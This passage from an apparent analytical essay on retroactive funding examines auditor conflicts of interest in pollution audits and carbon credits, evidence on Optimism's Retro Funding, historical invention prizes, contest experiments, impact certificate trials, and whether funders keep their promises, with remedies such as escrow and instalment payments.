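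In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for environmental audits across the state, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

### Carbon credits

Carbon credits show how the same conflict of interest can affect an international market in certified results. Each credit is supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. The number of credits depends on an estimate of the baseline, which is what emissions would have been without the project. The project's developer usually prepares this estimate, using a registry-approved method.

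Suppose a developer predicts that a forest would release 100,000 tonnes without protection. The forest actually releases 60,000, so the project earns 40,000 credits. If the true figure without protection would have been 65,000, only 5,000 of those credits are real. An auditor can't check the prediction by measuring the standing forest, because nobody can measure what would have happened without protection.

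Developers of carbon projects hire their auditors from a list that the registries approve, according to the climate news outlet Drilled. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) reports that auditors may favour their clients without consciously deciding to, and that rejecting a client's project can be very bad for business. The other parties provide little check, because sellers earn more when a project claims more credits, registries also gain, and buyers get a larger supply of offsets.

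Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, write that most offset projects researchers have examined closely greatly exaggerated their benefits. They warn that more than 80% of issued credits might not represent real emissions reductions. The projects examined may not be typical of the market, but even a much smaller share of false credits would be a serious problem.

Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) reports that auditors agreed large wind and hydropower projects in China needed income from carbon credits, although many already had state-backed finance and support from renewable energy mandates. Later analysis found that developers would probably have built the projects anyway.

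Verra, one of the main registries, rejects much of this criticism. In *Beyond the Headlines*, it argues that the critics misunderstand how third-party auditing works, and that some of the failures they describe were complex legal and governance problems. It also cites an outside scientist and its own technical review to dispute a well-known study which found that only 10% of Verra's forest credits represented real reductions. Verra may be right about particular studies, but its own review can't settle the matter, because Verra issued the credits.

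Verra also points to its new methods for calculating credits, according to REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*. Better methods could help a great deal if they mean that developers no longer set the baseline. But Carbon Market Watch doubts that marginal reforms will be enough while developers still hire and pay their auditors (*Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper*, 2025).

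### Arranging an independent check

A retroactive funder could copy most of the Gujarat reforms. It would choose checkers at random from a qualified list, pay them a flat fee from its own budget whatever they concluded, and send someone else to re-check a random sample of projects. The pneumococcal vaccine commitment also kept its assessors independent of the manufacturers.

The funder can deter bribes by re-checking only some of the projects. Suppose a false report would earn a project $12,000, and a checker caught lying would lose future work worth $30,000. If the funder re-checks 20% of reports at random, and a re-check always exposes a lie, lying would cost the checker $6,000 on average, so a bribe of $8,000 would be tempting. If the funder re-checks 50%, the expected loss rises to $15,000, which is more than the project could gain. The random sales in Kremer's patent auctions work in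 a similar way.

Independent checks add to the cost. If a fund pays 100 projects $12,000 each and every check costs $600, checking them all and re-checking a fifth would cost $72,000, or 6% of the awards. If the awards were $500 each, checking every project would cost more than the awards themselves. A funder could instead check a random sample and refuse future payments to anyone whose claims turn out to be false.

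The funder also needs to decide what to measure before the work starts. The re-checks in Gujarat were informative because both teams measured the same pollutants in the same places. In round 3, projects chose their own measures, so an independent checker could have confirmed every figure and still not known which project had done more. But when a measure is announced in advance, cheats know what to inflate, as the tea.xyz spam showed.

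When payment depends on what would have happened otherwise, the funder also has to settle the baseline in advance and choose someone with no stake in the project to estimate it. A forest fund could name similar unprotected forests before the project begins and compare them with the protected one afterwards. Without such a comparison, a second auditor would only re-check the emissions the first one measured, and the developer's prediction would still determine most of the payment.

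## Whether later payment changes what people do

We can also ask what would have happened without the payments. An independent checker may confirm that a piece of software is useful, but its author might have written it without the prospect of a reward.

Payment for past work is an incentive only if people expected it when they decided what to do. Suppose a programmer could earn $5,000 elsewhere in the time it would take her to write a library. If she thinks she has a 75% chance of an $8,000 reward, the library is worth $6,000 to her on average, so she writes it. At 50% it is worth $4,000, so she takes the other work. If she writes the library for her own reasons and the $8,000 comes as a surprise, the payment can't have caused the library, but it may pay for months of improvements and lead other programmers to expect similar rewards.

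A gift changes only what the recipient does after the money arrives, while an incentive changes the work people do beforehand, including the work of people who hoped for a reward and never got one. Comparing paid and unpaid projects after a funding round therefore mostly measures the effect of the gift.

### Applications in Season 7

Teams in Optimism's Season 7 had a good chance to respond to the prospect of payment, because the scoring formula was public and rewards came monthly. By July 2025, with one month left to assess, the programme for applications had awarded 6.6 million OP to 200 of 325 applicants. The median award was 9,000 OP and the largest was 330,000 OP.

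Optimism compared the applicants' results in January, the month before the programme started, with those in June. The value of the assets users had deposited with them rose 21%, from about $3.8 billion to $4.6 billion, and their transactions rose 29%. But two large financial applications, Uniswap and Morpho, together took in more than $1 billion. Without those two, the value held in funded projects fell by $235 million. Among the 100 projects that received the most money, transactions rose at 46 and fell at 43.

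Some of the growth probably came from other projects on Optimism's networks. The funded projects' share of all deposits there rose from 84% to 93%, while projects outside the programme lost deposits. The networks as a whole still gained $417 million in deposits, while Arbitrum, a rival network, lost $580 million. However, Optimism's networks and Arbitrum only began to diverge in April, and many of the funded projects also received other grants and incentives.

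The analysis also compares the programme's cost with Optimism's revenue, both measured in ETH, Ethereum's currency.

| | Revenue | Payments | Revenue per ETH paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 4 | 3,258 ETH | 5,820 ETH | 0.56 |
| Season 7 applications | 3,177 ETH | 2,713 ETH | 1.17 |

The ratio doubled because the payments shrank, even though revenue fell slightly. Optimism paid out fewer tokens, and each token was worth about 30% less in ETH. At round 4's exchange rate, the Season 7 ratio would have been about 0.83. The revenue figure also covers everything Optimism earned, including fees it would have collected without the programme. The payment figure leaves out the separate budget for developer tools.

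Interviews with dozens of teams provide more direct evidence about incentives. Young teams that had found some users often said the rewards were decisive in letting them hire or focus on their most promising work. They were also more likely to consider the programme's measures when planning. Mature projects generally didn't change their plans. They treated the tokens as a supplement and often spent them on attracting deposits.

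The mature projects were much less enthusiastic than the others, and recipients' incentive to praise a programme that pays them doesn't explain that difference. Optimism lists Morpho, one of the two applications behind the headline growth, as an example of a mature project, so Morpho belongs to the group that the rewards influenced least. Projects that were more than a year old and active on several networks received about 49% of the money. Much of the budget may therefore have gone to teams that would have done the same work anyway.

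### Why the analysis doesn't show cause and effect

Optimism didn't claim that the programme caused the growth. Teams could calculate their likely scores, so strong projects had more reason to apply. The formula changed during the season, and six months was too short to tell whether any gains would last. A retroactive programme also selects projects because they have already done well, so its figures would look impressive even if its money had no effect.

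The analysis proposes three ways to get better evidence:

- Choose a group of projects that only just qualify, fund half of them at random, and follow both halves.
- Set a clear threshold for payment and compare projects just above it with projects just below it, a method called regression discontinuity.
- Give some projects surprise bonuses at random and see whether they grow faster.

Optimism has already used the second method on an airdrop, a free distribution of tokens to users. Its *Lessons in Causality* reports that people just above the 50 OP threshold for receiving tokens were 4.2 percentage points more likely to remain active after 30 days than people just below it. After 60 days the difference was 2.8 points.

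All three methods would improve on a comparison of January with June, but they mainly test what recipients do after receiving money. A surprise bonus can't have motivated the work that earned it. Funding half of the borderline projects and comparing the two halves would also miss any extra effort that both made in the hope of qualifying. A programme could do well on these tests because its gifts are useful, or do badly even though the prospect of payment had motivated everyone.

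### What happened after round 3

Earlier research on Optimism's round 3 has the same difficulty. Cervone's *What's been the impact of Retro Funding so far?* compares 315 open-source projects that took part with 852 that had never received retroactive funding. Over a year, the number of full-time developers, estimated from public records of code changes, grew by 13.9% in the participating projects and fell by 0.4% in the others.

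In the study, 176 projects applying for the first time in round 4 grew by 18% before receiving any retroactive money. The hope of a reward may have already encouraged them, or growing projects may be more likely to apply. In either case, the growth of the round 3 projects is weak evidence that the payments themselves helped.

Cervone did find one clear response to the rules. More than 50 projects made their code public because Round 4 required it of applicants. But publishing existing code takes little effort, and some of these projects had been running for months or years. The tea.xyz spam had already shown that people will do a great deal for an expected reward, but it is much harder to show that they will do more useful work.

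In a later study, *Early experiments with synthetic controls and causal inference*, Cervone tried to estimate what would have happened without the round 3 payments. The synthetic control method weights several unfunded groups of projects so that their combined history matches the funded group's history before the payment. If the match is good, any later difference between them estimates the payment's effect.

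The funded projects had about 150 to 200 more monthly active developers than the comparison group. Cervone presented this as an early experiment and gave no range of uncertainty. In his published example code, the weights are set by matching the groups from October 2023 to October 2024, a period that includes months after the payments arrived in January 2024. Matching the groups after the payments would tend to hide part of any effect, so the true gap could be larger. It also prevents the usual check of how well the groups matched before the payments.

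Studies of other funding for open-source software suggest that money can support more work without attracting more people. *Measuring the Invisible* (2026) used a version of synthetic control to study Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays for work on widely used software. Funded projects made and accepted more changes to their code, but their number of contributors did not measurably grow. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) found a short-term rise in code changes after developers received their first donation through GitHub's sponsorship scheme. Retroactive payments could plausibly have similar effects by acting as gifts, but so could grants, which don't make anyone wait.

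### The budget cut

Optimism's *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings* gives "unclear ROI" (return on investment) as the reason for drastic cuts to retroactive funding in Season 8. Other programmes had the simpler goal of attracting deposits, so their returns were easier to compare. The summary adds that its evaluations left out the cost of running the programmes.

Optimism's Budget Board, a separate advisory board with six members, had trouble turning this evidence into a funding amount. In its *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8*, it first suggested 87 million OP for two seasons. A week later it recommended 20 million for one season. Its final proposal was at most 5 million, including at least 3.65 million for developer tools, compared with 16 million in Season 7.

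In its first draft, the board had scored the programme's effectiveness at 0 on a scale from −2 to +2, because it was too early to judge. Most of the 87 million came from other considerations, especially a fall in the token's price, which meant that paying out the same value took more tokens. Critics objected that nobody had shown the programme to be better than destroying the tokens. The contributor who proposed the cut to 5 million argued that the low price was a reason to save tokens for later, and pointed out that rewarding past work makes it harder to link payments to later results.

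The board had good reason to be cautious, but "unclear" doesn't mean the programme had failed. Optimism had spent years improving its measures of which projects were useful, but those measures could not show whether the projects existed because of the rewards.

### A century of farming prizes

Prizes announced in advance are easier to study, because researchers know when people learned of the reward and what they had to do to win it. One of the longest records comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held yearly competitions for farm machinery. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) covers 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939. The Society normally published its list of prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the machines, sometimes on working farms.

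The Society might have offered more prizes for technologies that were already advancing quickly, so a simple comparison could mislead. Brunt and colleagues therefore focused on 1856 to 1872, when the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed three-year schedule that inventions were unlikely to match by coincidence. They compared each type of machine with itself over time, allowing for general trends. They counted competition entries, patents, and patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, a sign that the inventions were valuable.

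The table shows the estimated effect of offering one gold medal, before allowing for any cash prizes offered alongside it.

| Period | Competition entries | Patents | Renewed patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1839–1939 | +53% | +2%, not significant | No data |
| 1853–1880 | +64% | −1%, not significant | +9%, not significant |
| 1856–1872, with rotation | +144% | +16% | +23% |

Prizes attracted entries, but the evidence that they produced more inventions comes almost entirely from the 17 years of rotation. Even in those years, doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1%. The gold medal's effect on renewed patents was no longer statistically significant after controlling for cash prizes. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in all the years studied, so a few unusual competitions could have strongly influenced the results.

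Rotation may have worked better because inventors had longer to prepare. It may also have encouraged them to delay inventions until the right year, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were. Brunt and colleagues acknowledge this and add that inventors may have sought patents simply to protect machines they were about to show to rivals. On the other hand, the study misses useful inventions that nobody patented.

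Prizes could also have drawn inventors away from other kinds of machinery. Brunt and colleagues found no significant sign that individual inventors switched categories to follow the prizes, and concluded in 2011 that switching couldn't explain the increase. The published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), concludes more cautiously that switching can explain only part of the increase.

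The cash prizes averaged only about a third of the price of a single winning machine, but winners also valued the award because it was excellent advertising. Public recognition from a retroactive funder might be similarly valuable, if people trust the funder's judgment.

### When inventors ignore prizes

The Royal Society of Arts had less success. Between 1754 and 1782 it offered about 6,000 prizes but paid only a third of them. Some of the unpaid offers were old prizes listed again, but many had attracted no interest. Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, compared a random sample of about 2,500 awards from 1754 to 1850 with patent records and biographies of the winners.

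Winners of the Society's awards had to give up any patent on the same invention, which gave people with valuable ideas a reason not to seek one. John Morris, a carpenter, turned down an award of 20 guineas for improved window shutters because he preferred to patent them. Only 14.8% of the awards in the sample were for patentable work, partly because so many went to artists. Fields in which the Society gave medals later produced fewer patents than other fields.

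The Society was also bad at choosing targets. It offered prizes for spinning wheels in 1795, decades after the invention of spinning machines. In 1760 it offered £10 for making marbled paper, then raised the prize to £100 after potential applicants complained that the method was worth far more.

Khan's study shows who accepted the prizes, but not how much those people would have invented without them. The negative link between prizes and later patents might also reflect the Society's preference for unpromising fields. Khan makes the fair criticism that inventors in Brunt and colleagues' study could win a prize and hold a patent for the same machine. That study therefore shows the effect of offering prizes alongside patents, not that prizes could replace patents.

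A funder of free software is less likely to attract only weaker work, because an author who gives a library away has no patent income to lose. That risk could return if the funder required successful companies to open their code, since the companies with the most valuable code would have the most reason to refuse.

An inventor who can't guess what judges will reward has little reason to work towards a prize. Khan, in *Inventing in the Shadow of the Patent System*, found that awards at nineteenth-century fairs in Massachusetts were largely unpredictable and unrelated to an invention's commercial success, though they provided useful publicity. Retroactive funding rounds have the same problem when their rules and judges keep changing.

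### Experiments with contests

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of hidden differences between people who compete for prizes and those who don't. In *The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2012) ran a ten-day contest on TopCoder, a site where programmers compete to solve problems, to write software that chose the best medical supplies for a space mission. They placed 1,040 participants in groups of 20 and offered some groups, chosen at random, $1,000 to divide among the best performers.

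People in groups with the prize reported working nine to ten hours more. The average across all participants was about 10.5 hours, which implies the prize raised typical hours from roughly 6 to 16. The organisers got nearly 200 extra hours from each group for $1,000, or little more than $5 an hour.

This is strong evidence that a known reward can increase effort, even when most people will win little or nothing. But the hours are self-reported, and the participants had already chosen to join a programming contest. Extra hours may also add little value if the payer needs only the best solution. Among participants who competed individually, being assigned to that format because they preferred it added about eight hours, nearly as many as the prize did.

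Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, tested whether dividing a prize affects the kind of work people do. They ran a weekend contest in Mexico to find ways for small clinics to share medical equipment. They randomly assigned 93 individuals and 39 teams to compete for either a single $15,000 prize or ten prizes totaling the same amount, with $6,000 for first place.

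About a third of the competitors in each half submitted something, and the overall quality was similar. Judges who didn't know which prizes the competitors had been offered rated the single-prize work as more novel, 3.2 against 2.6 on a five-point scale. That is some evidence that a large top prize encourages people to take risks, which matters for retroactive rounds that pay every project a similar amount. But the experiment had only 42 submissions and about half the planned number of competitors. It also had no group without a prize, so it can't show whether either arrangement produced more work than offering no prize.

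These studies suggest that rewards announced in advance are more likely to change what people do than retroactive ones, but they don't show that every reward announced in advance works. Most of the money in the pneumococcal vaccine commitment, for instance, went to companies whose research was already well advanced. The two experiments lasted days, and participants knew exactly what they could win. Retroactive funders often ask people to work for months towards a reward of unknown size, under rules the funders may not have written yet.

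### Testing the promise

An experiment on retroactive funding would need to randomise both the promise of payment and the payment itself. A funder could take similar projects that have not yet received retroactive money and divide them at random into three groups.

| Group | Before the work | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The funder promises to reward good results | It pays for good results |
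| Surprise | The funder says nothing about a reward | It pays for good results by the same standard |
| Comparison | The funder says nothing about a reward | It pays nothing |

Independent judges would assess all the projects just before the payments, without knowing which group each belonged to. If the promise group had done more useful work than the other two, that would show that expecting payment helped. The judges would assess the groups again a year after the payments, and any difference between the surprise and comparison groups would show the effect of receiving money without expecting it. The funder would have to set aside the money at the start so that doubts about whether it would pay didn't weaken the test.

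The experiment would need many projects because results vary so much. Each group would need about 360 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21 standard deviations, which is how much pollution fell after Gujarat's audit reforms. Detecting an effect twice as large would require about 90 projects per group, or 270 in total, fewer than the 325 that applied in Season 7.

The promise would be hard to keep secret in a small community where everyone discusses funding. Teams in the other groups might hear about it and start hoping for money too, or their contributors might leave to join a project in the promise group. Optimism also argues that programmes like Retro Funding affect all of its projects at once, which makes it hard to keep an unaffected comparison group.

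The farming prizes suggest a more practical version. A funder could divide its field into a dozen or more categories, such as security tools and teaching materials, and draw lots to decide which ones to reward in each of the next three years. It would publish the schedule before anyone started work, and judge every category every year, including those it wasn't paying for. Nobody would have to keep a secret, and every category would get a turn. To check whether teams had merely postponed work, the funder would also need to compare output over the whole three years with output before the schedule began.

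## Whether the payer keeps the promise, and who finances the wait

A published schedule of rewards changes what people do only if they believe the funder will stick to it. They have good reason to be wary, because the work already exists by the time payment is due. A funder that wanted a free software library can use the library whether or not it pays the author. Economists call this a commitment problem, because the funder gains from making the promise and then from breaking it. South Carolina broke such a promise when it stopped paying Eli Whitney for his cotton gin.

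A funder keeps its promise mostly because it wants more work later, and people who have seen it refuse to pay won't rely on it again. The promise is therefore less reliable when the funder has less interest in the next project.

### What doubt does to an investment

The investor in the earlier example paid 20 for shares in a project with a 30% chance of success. A retro funder would pay 100 for success, so she expected 30 on average. That calculation left out the wait and the possibility that the funder wouldn't pay. With both included, the shares are worth this much to her today:

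chance of success × reward × chance that the funder pays ÷ (1 + interest rate)^years

If she could earn 10% a year elsewhere, an expected 30 in three years is worth about 22.5 now, which still covers the cost of 20. If there is only an even chance that the funder will pay, the shares are worth about 11.3, so the project goes unfunded.

| Wait | Funder certain to pay | 75% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
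| 1 year | 27.3 | 20.5 | 13.6 |
| 3 years | 22.5 | 16.9 | 11.3 |
| 5 years | 18.6 | 14.0 | 9.3 |

If the wait is three years, she has to be at least 89% sure that the funder will pay. If it is five years, she would turn the project down even if payment were certain. Promising a bigger reward doesn't solve the problem, because with a three-year wait and an even chance of payment, she would need a promise of about 177 for a success that the funder values at 100, and a promise to overpay is even harder to believe.

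A worker without an investor also has to discount for the wait. Someone living on a credit card at 20% interest would value that expected 30 at about 17.4, even if payment were certain. Investors are useful because waiting usually costs them less, but they can't remove the doubt about whether the funder will pay. They are also likely to take that doubt more seriously than a volunteer who enjoys the work.

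### Optimism's pause

Optimism seemed to be a highly reliable payer. It had set aside a fifth of its token supply, about 859 million OP, for retroactive funding. After the first four rounds, Briman and colleagues described $1.3 billion as reserved for future rounds.

On 8 January 2026, Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced that the programme would not run for at least 12 months. It added that the Optimism Foundation might propose using some or all of the roughly 775 million OP left in the reserve for something else.

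The Foundation decided on the pause because it wanted to concentrate on selling its technology to large institutions and on the one public good it makes itself, the software that its networks run on. It had also concluded that coordinating many separate teams was inefficient and did little to decentralise the things that mattered. On the same day, it proposed spending half of its networks' revenue on buying back OP for a year. The pause followed a bad period for the business. *Optimism's Ugly Year* (Inabinet, 2026) describes how momentum slowed during 2025 and growth came to depend on a single partner network, Base.

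This can happen without bad faith. The Foundation had decided it needed outside contributors less than before, so it had less to lose by disappointing them.

Optimism paid the final awards for Season 7, and it had never promised anyone a particular sum from the reserve. For Season 8, however, the Citizens' House approved two new retroactive programmes in the summer of 2025, for developer tools and applications, as the *Optimism Gov Summary* for late July reports. A team that had started work because of that vote had nothing to apply for, because no new rounds or programmes began after Season 7, according to the Optimism Foundation's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026).

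Optimism paid in its own token, so even a promise it kept could lose much of its value. Gonzalez (2026), in *Governance Review #81*, reports that budgets approved in mid-2025 assumed 4,580 OP to one ETH. By the end of Season 8 the rate was about 11,000, so the value of an 11,000 OP award had fallen from 2.4 ETH to about 1 ETH. The leads of Optimism's governance councils asked for another 3.1 million OP to restore their budgets, but teams hoping for a retroactive award had no agreed budget on which to base such a request.

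In June 2026 the Optimism Foundation also suspended the Citizens' House, the body that had decided the awards. *Governance Update #12* says the suspension will last "for the indefinite future". It cites low and falling participation, and argues that separate votes for networks, applications and users are no longer useful now that large customers have more control over which software upgrades they adopt.

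Optimism's plans changed quickly in this period. In January, the Optimism Foundation's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) said that the Developer Advisory Board, a group of technical reviewers, would carry on as before. By July, according to L2BEAT's *Governance Review #100*, delegates were voting on whether to dissolve the board and two councils that handled grants.

### How the delegates reacted

Few delegates who commented defended retroactive funding itself. GFX Labs, which votes on behalf of token holders, replied to the January guide that it generally agreed with the pause, though it had tried to stay out of the Citizens' House's affairs. It complained instead that the Foundation had kept changing the goals of other grant programmes, including one worth 12 million OP whose eligibility rules changed during the process. In its view, the Foundation had long been leading experiments that were supposed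 to be led by the community.

Gonzalez, who represents the research group L2BEAT in governance, called the new structure pragmatic but warned that it left less room for experiments and participation. One commenter responded to the suspension of the Citizens' House by congratulating the Foundation on "officially killing the DAO", meaning the organisation run by its members' votes. Another accepted the reasons for the suspension but asked the Foundation to state the conditions for bringing the house back.

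Some people had doubted Optimism's commitment before the 2026 pause. When Optimism dropped "public goods" from the programme's everyday name, the critic Karapetsas asked whether the idea had been "just a meme to pull us all in", as Unchained's *Optimism's 3 Billion Retroactive Funding Round Draws Criticism for Name Change* reported. Optimism's spokeswoman said that the shorter name was clearer for newcomers. The pause doesn't prove Karapetsas right, because Optimism had by then committed more than 80 million OP to past work, which is a large sum to spend only on marketing.

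### What became of the reserve

The January announcement said a proposal to reallocate the reserve "may" follow, but the guide to Season 9 said the Foundation would make that proposal during the season. The season ended in June, and the Foundation's list of upcoming proposals that month didn't mention the retroactive reserve.

The reserve was still in place in August 2026. The Optimism Foundation reported that 81.4 million OP, or 9.5% of the original allocation, had gone to retroactive awards, and it described the other 777.6 million as "preserved for future retroactive rewards". It forecast that none of the remaining tokens would enter circulation before the end of April 2027. No round is scheduled, and the voters who used to award the tokens no longer have that role.

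Optimism did change the purpose of another reserve, the 546.9 million OP it had left for airdrops. In August 2026 a governance vote turned this into a fund for partnership deals and incentives, controlled by the Optimism Foundation. The vote needed 51% approval, according to Optimism's voting page. In *Re-designating the User Airdrop Allocation as the Strategic Ecosystem Fund*, the Foundation acknowledged that the sharpest criticism had been about accountability, but it declined to publish the terms of individual deals because doing so would weaken its position in negotiations.

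That vote didn't touch the retroactive reserve, but it shows that labelling tokens for a purpose does little to protect them. Token holders also have a reason to want the reserve left unspent, since putting more tokens into circulation tends to lower the price of theirs. When the Foundation announced its buyback plan, Ryan Wyatt, the head of another blockchain company, suggested "as an OP holder" that governance commit to locking up or destroying some of the unspent allocations. He included the retroactive reserve among them, according to Coinspeaker (2026).

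### Trials of impact certificates

Impact certificates are supposed to spare workers the wait for payment, because investors fund the project and collect the later reward. Several small trials have tested whether investors will do this.

| Trial | Invested beforehand | Paid for results |
|---|---|---|
| Impact Purchase, 2015 | Nothing | $1,000 a round |
| ACX forecasting mini-grants, 2023 | $33,220 in 18 projects | About $31,000 |
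| Open Philanthropy essay contest, 2023 | Five essays had certificates | Nothing, as none of the five won |
| Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24 | Less than the organisers had hoped | $16,000 to 12 projects |
| ChinaTalk essay contest, 2023–24 | Nothing | $6,000 prize pool |
| ACX impact market, 2024 | About $50,000 in 12 projects | Unclear |

In the Impact Purchase, Christiano and Grace bought only finished work, so nobody had to wait or trust a promise. The project tested little besides how to price a certificate.

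The 2023 mini-grants were the first full test. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten (ACX) and the funding platform Manifund promised at least $20,000 for successful forecasting projects. Investors chose which projects to back, and about six months later five judges valued each one. The organisers offered to pay each project's median valuation, a total of $21,125 for all 18. At those prices only one project made a profit for its investor, who had put $300 into a course at the University of Maryland that the judges valued at $7,500.

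The organisers then raised their offers for two other projects they particularly liked, which took the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three. Investors as a group still lost money, because the new total was less than the $33,220 they had put in and some of it went to founders who had kept shares.

So the payers more than kept their promise. The investors' choices were more disappointing, since the scheme depends on investors who can predict what funders will value. Their largest investment, about $8,000, went to subsidise real-money prediction markets, and the judges struggled to see what this added to the many that already existed. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a website that presents forecasts like a newspaper, because its founder had priced it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the organisers later valued it at $6,000. With an ordinary grant,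 he could have asked for his costs and built the site.

The fixed payment date also caused a problem, because one project, a certificate market for journalism in India, wasn't finished when the judges met. One judge valued it at $50,000, but the median valuation was $1,000. Alexander let the holders choose between taking $1,000 immediately and waiting until the project was finished, when they might be able to sell to him for between $0 and $10,000. This was a sensible solution, though holders who waited had to trust him for longer.

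Manifund next tried an essay contest about AI, for which Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, was offering $225,000 in prizes. Manifund invited entrants to sell shares in their possible winnings, but most refused, including all the eventual winners. The essays were already written by the time anyone could invest, so the investors had no work to finance. Manifund called the attempt "kind of a flop". The ChinaTalk contest, for essays predicting China's future, attracted no investors.

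Manifund evaluated results every month for the Manifold Community Fund, which rewarded projects useful to a prediction-market site. Founders found the comments useful but ignored the offers to buy their certificates. Each offer covered only the work done so far, while the certificate also carried a claim on future work, so founders had reason to keep it until the final round. The judges grew tired of the task and delivered their last evaluations a month late. The best projects had received no investment beforehand, and Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

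### The 2024 market and its five funders

The 2024 ACX market was more ambitious. Alexander first gave $1.35 million in ordinary grants to 33 projects, and applicants he turned down could sell certificates instead. Manifund named five possible buyers: the Long-Term Future Fund, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, the Animal Welfare Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Alexander's next round of grants. Together they gave away between $5 million and $33 million a year.

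The funds were to judge a finished project as if it were a new proposal that was certain to succeed. If a fund would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of going well, it should pay $40,000 once the conference had gone well. Nothing bound the funds to do this. They could decide for themselves what the original odds had been, and the announcement described them as having "expressed interest". Alexander told investors that the arrangement relied on trusting the people involved. One commenter on the announcement thought that "funders will do whatever they feel like" and that some investors would feel misled. Another, who had discussed the design with Alexander, had worried that investors were taking on extra risk without extra reward.

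Any profit also had to go to charity. This let Manifund open the market to everyone, whereas the 2023 trial had admitted only accredited investors, but nobody could be personally compensated for a loss or a long wait. Investment was slow. Halfway through, Manifund recruited 24 volunteers and gave most of them $500 each from a donor, Anton Makiievskyi. They helped to allocate about $17,000 in a market that raised about $50,000, so a good part of the money that was supposed to show investors' confidence had been given to them.

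It's unclear what the five funders paid in 2025. *What happened to impact markets?*, a later retrospective by one of Manifund's founders, gives no figure. In a reply to a reader, he says only that Manifund hasn't done "really large retro funding". The largest trial so far therefore doesn't show whether a group of established funders will honour an informal promise.

### Why the effort faded

At the end of 2023, Manifund still thought impact certificates were its most exciting project, although only $45,000 went to them that year, compared with about $2 million for its ordinary grants. It considered finding retroactive funders the hardest part, because most donors think of funding as paying for future work. A few months later Manifund was less enthusiastic, reporting that investors were hard to attract and that it hadn't found a case where certificates had led to better funding decisions.

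The retrospective attributes the decline mainly to the projects' small scale. Finding someone to study a project, agree on a price and follow its progress takes about as much effort for a $2,000 project as for a much larger one, and few people are good at it. The delay also hurt Manifund. After the first investments in 2023, its staff had nothing to do on the trial for six months and meanwhile started a different programme, which gave selected experts budgets to make grants. Of the two, only the new programme grew. When the founder proposed a session on impact markets at a recent conference, with Christiano among the speakers, nobody signed up.

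He still thinks these markets are the best way to coordinate charity on a large scale, and that AI could make unusual projects cheaper to value. For now, he suggests that many founders start companies instead. Charitable funders can invest in a company or promise to buy what it produces, and courts and investors already know how to handle disputes about shares and pay.

That helps the investor, but a company that gives away its software still needs someone to pay for it later, and the pilots were too small to show whether anyone reliably would. The only trial with known results in which investors took a real risk involved two organisers, about $31,000 and a wait of six months. It provides little evidence about whether a payer would keep a promise to pay millions in three years.

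### Putting money aside

The most direct remedy is escrow, in which the funder hands the money to an independent holder before the work starts. If escrow removed all doubt about payment, it would raise the value of the investor's shares from 11.3 back to 22.5. But the funder can't use the money in the meantime. With ten projects like hers, it should expect to pay 300 for three successes, but it could owe as much as 1,000. If the projects succeed or fail independently, a deposit of 300 would fall short about 35% of the time, and a deposit of 500 about 5% of the time.

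Optimism's reserve resembled escrow, but the payer could still take the money back, which escrow is meant to prevent. Optimism's governance had approved an upgrade that made token transfers automatic once voters approved them, without the Foundation's help. The upgrade stops the Foundation from blocking an approved payment, but doesn't oblige anyone to hold a vote. Some delegates had noticed this problem earlier. The *Accelerated Decentralization Proposal For Optimism* objected that proposals needed the Foundation's approval to reach a vote.

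Escrow also fails if the funder still controls the judging, because the funder can declare the results worthless and reclaim its deposit. If the funder promises to give away the whole pool, however the judges rate individual projects, it can't save money by rating them all poorly. But the total payout is then the same whether the year's work was good or poor.

### Contracts

The pneumococcal vaccine commitment relied on binding contracts, which worked because both sides could specify in advance what counted as a suitable vaccine and how many doses the manufacturer had to supply. A contract to reward "whatever turns out to be useful" would be much harder to enforce, because the funder could argue that the result wasn't useful enough. Contracts therefore suit prizes and purchase commitments better than open-ended retroactive rounds, unless the contract names an independent judge and binds the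 funder to accept the verdict.

A promise to pay later is also worth little if the funder goes broke. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, aimed to give away at least $100 million a year, and possibly more than $1 billion. Around April it approved a $500,000 grant to Manifund's parent organisation. FTX collapsed that November. The grant had paid for work on a charity programme that was still running in 2024. If the fund had instead promised to reward results in three years, the promise would have been worthless within months. Money in escrow would have been safer, if creditors couldn't reach it.

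### Smaller payments, sooner

A funder can also reduce how much investors have to trust it by paying in instalments. Suppose it judges the project every year for three years and pays a third of the reward each time. If the chance that it is still paying falls steadily to one half by the end, the investor's shares are worth about 16.2, compared with 11.3 for a single payment. That is still less than her 20, but she would find out after a year whether the funder was paying, and could stop supporting the project if it wasn't.

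Season 7 paid awards monthly, so teams collected most of their money as they went along and lost only future rounds to the pause six months after the season ended. According to Gitcoin, Filecoin moved its third and largest round, of 585,000 FIL, to a system that pays continuously. The Manifold Community Fund shows the limits of this approach. Frequent judging is tedious, and it suits work that produces something visible each month, while a three-year research project may have nothing to show until the end.

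### Part of the money up front

Gitcoin's tooling round paid 12 projects $83,800 of its $123,800 budget upfront, according to the *GG24 Public Goods Tooling Development Round*. This gave the teams income while they worked, and only about a third of the budget depended on the promise of later payment.

The same approach would also make the investor's project worthwhile. If the funder gives her 10 now and spreads the other 20 she expects over three yearly instalments, the package is worth about 20.8 to her, just above the cost.

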